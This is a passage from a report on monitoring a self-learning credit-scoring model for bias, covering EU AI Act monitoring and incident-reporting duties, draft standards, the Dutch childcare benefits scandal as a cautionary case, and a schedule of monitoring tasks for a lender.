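| 26 | Suspend use of a system that may present a risk, and inform the authorities. |
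| 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan. |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. |

The chapter with Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the lender's duties presumably start then.

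If EU financial law already sets rules for the lender's internal governance, following them will satisfy most of Article 17. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting, which are the parts that matter most for bias. The lender's financial supervisor would normally enforce the Act as well.

Recital 155, an explanatory note on the AI Act Explorer website, calls monitoring after release "key" to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. But Article 72 doesn't mention bias or require separate results for each group. The European Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. Under the amended Act, it is now to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the lender's duties begin. Deman argues that the Act leaves a gap on emergent bias, which first appears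 when people use a system. A plan that reported only overall accuracy would not help close that gap.

Unlawful discrimination should count as a serious incident, because the definition includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A breach of the lender's own limit would not count if it turned out to have a lawful explanation. Telling the two apart may take longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting, but the Act allows an incomplete first report. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

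A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. The lender might break this rule if it retrained the faulty model to see what happened. It should first save a copy of that version with its training data and logs.

The lender must also keep its technical documentation for ten years, but Article 4a will require it to delete applicants' sensitive data much sooner. Its release reports should therefore contain only group totals.

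### Guidance and standards

Standards are voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved, but without a presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft |
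| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | International technical report, adopted in Europe in 2023 |

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives June 2026 as the date of EN 18286's approval and lists it as not yet harmonised. Portail Qualité lists the three drafts as under development. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group finished its draft on risk management in December and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The European adoption of ISO/IEC TR 24027 appears in AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements.

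To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of Europe's standards bodies, decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well. They will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so early users should expect revisions.

The draft standard on bias may be less demanding than its title suggests. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification". If the final standard keeps this approach, its effect will depend heavily on how well each firm writes its own requirement. A lender that specified a 20-point tolerance could follow a good process and still treat group B badly.

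NIST's report is not binding and mostly describes open problems. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Bias has no category of its own and could fit into several, so in a large firm, the engineers and the compliance team might each assume that the other is measuring it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

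The Dutch tax authorities' risk model, which used nationality as a risk factor, shows what can happen when such a programme is missing or ineffective. According to Deman, it affected at least 35,000 parents. The authorities made wrongly accused families repay large sums. Some fell into poverty, and some lost custody of their children.

Deman describes the model as self-learning, but we can't tell from that description how much it changed in use. Learning could have made matters worse if wrongful accusations were fed back into the model as examples of fraud.

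The model was also only part of the problem, because officials often demanded full repayment for minor mistakes. A failure analysis would have had to consider this, since a false accusation that leads to a phone call is much less severe than one that leads to a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

Several checks could have limited the damage. A review before launch could have rejected nationality as a factor. Independent checks on a random sample of applications from citizens and non-citizens, whatever their scores, could have shown how often the authorities wrongly accused each group. Families could also have challenged the decisions more easily if they had understood them, but Deman notes that the system was too opaque for that.

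Most of the important warnings came from outside. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authorities' harsh treatment of 232 families in a case that began with an investigation of a childminding agency. Journalists pursued the story from 2018. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned. The model had been introduced in 2013, four years before the Ombudsman's report and more than seven years before the resignation. A lender should therefore treat complaints as evidence about its system and assign someone outside the lending department to read them.

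### How often organisations monitor bias

There are few good figures on how many organisations check their models for bias. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, but only 44% said they had checked for bias. The question covered any local evaluation, so the share that monitored bias continuously was probably smaller.

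More is known about what hinders monitoring. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops in 2025, which included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained about a lack of trusted standards, the cost of staff and computing, and the difficulty of keeping up with new releases from suppliers. Competition also gave firms a reason to put less effort into oversight. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Rao and colleagues focused on generative AI. They didn't count how many organisations have each problem, so their findings can't be used to rank the problems.

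Davis and colleagues note that a supplier's licence may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain a model, even after the hospital has shown that the model's performance is drifting. A lender that bought its model might face the same problem. The contract should therefore give the buyer the right to pause the model, get its logs and return to an earlier version. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to distinguish drift from chance, and Davis and colleagues suggest that they could pool their monitoring.

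Davis and colleagues also noted in 2022 that hospitals lacked guidance on when fairness drift should lead them to pause a tool. The complaint in NIST's workshops about having no plan for an anomaly suggests the problem remained three years later. Before the first alarm, the lender can at least solve it for itself by writing down the limit, the action and the person responsible.

### An operating schedule for the lender

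| When | Task | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Check that the log is complete and includes model versions. Read the monitor's results. | Monitoring team |
| Daily | Answer any alarm and, if necessary, pause learning or roll back. | Duty engineer |
| Monthly | Report the gap and its margin of error for the month and the latest three months, with approvals and repayment rates for each group. | Monitoring team |
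| Monthly | Check named subgroups for very large gaps. Review complaints and staff overrides. | Monitoring team |
| Monthly | Run one test breach on a copy of the log. Update the count of credits. | Internal audit |
| At each update | Run the replay, the shadow run and the staged release. Compare the new model with the current one and the fixed reference version. | Model developers |
| At each update | Read a random sample of decisions from each group, then approve or reject the release. | Head of lending, with the monitoring team |
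| At each update | Save the old version and restart the release monitor. | Duty engineer |
| Yearly | Test each named subgroup against the 5-point limit. Record unresolved cases. | Monitoring team |
| Yearly | Run the full set of monitor tests and an unannounced drill. Practise a rollback and test the fallback rule. | Internal audit |
| Yearly | Review the measure, the tolerance, the accepted justifications and the list of subgroups, with advice from lawyers and people from the affected groups. | Risk committee |
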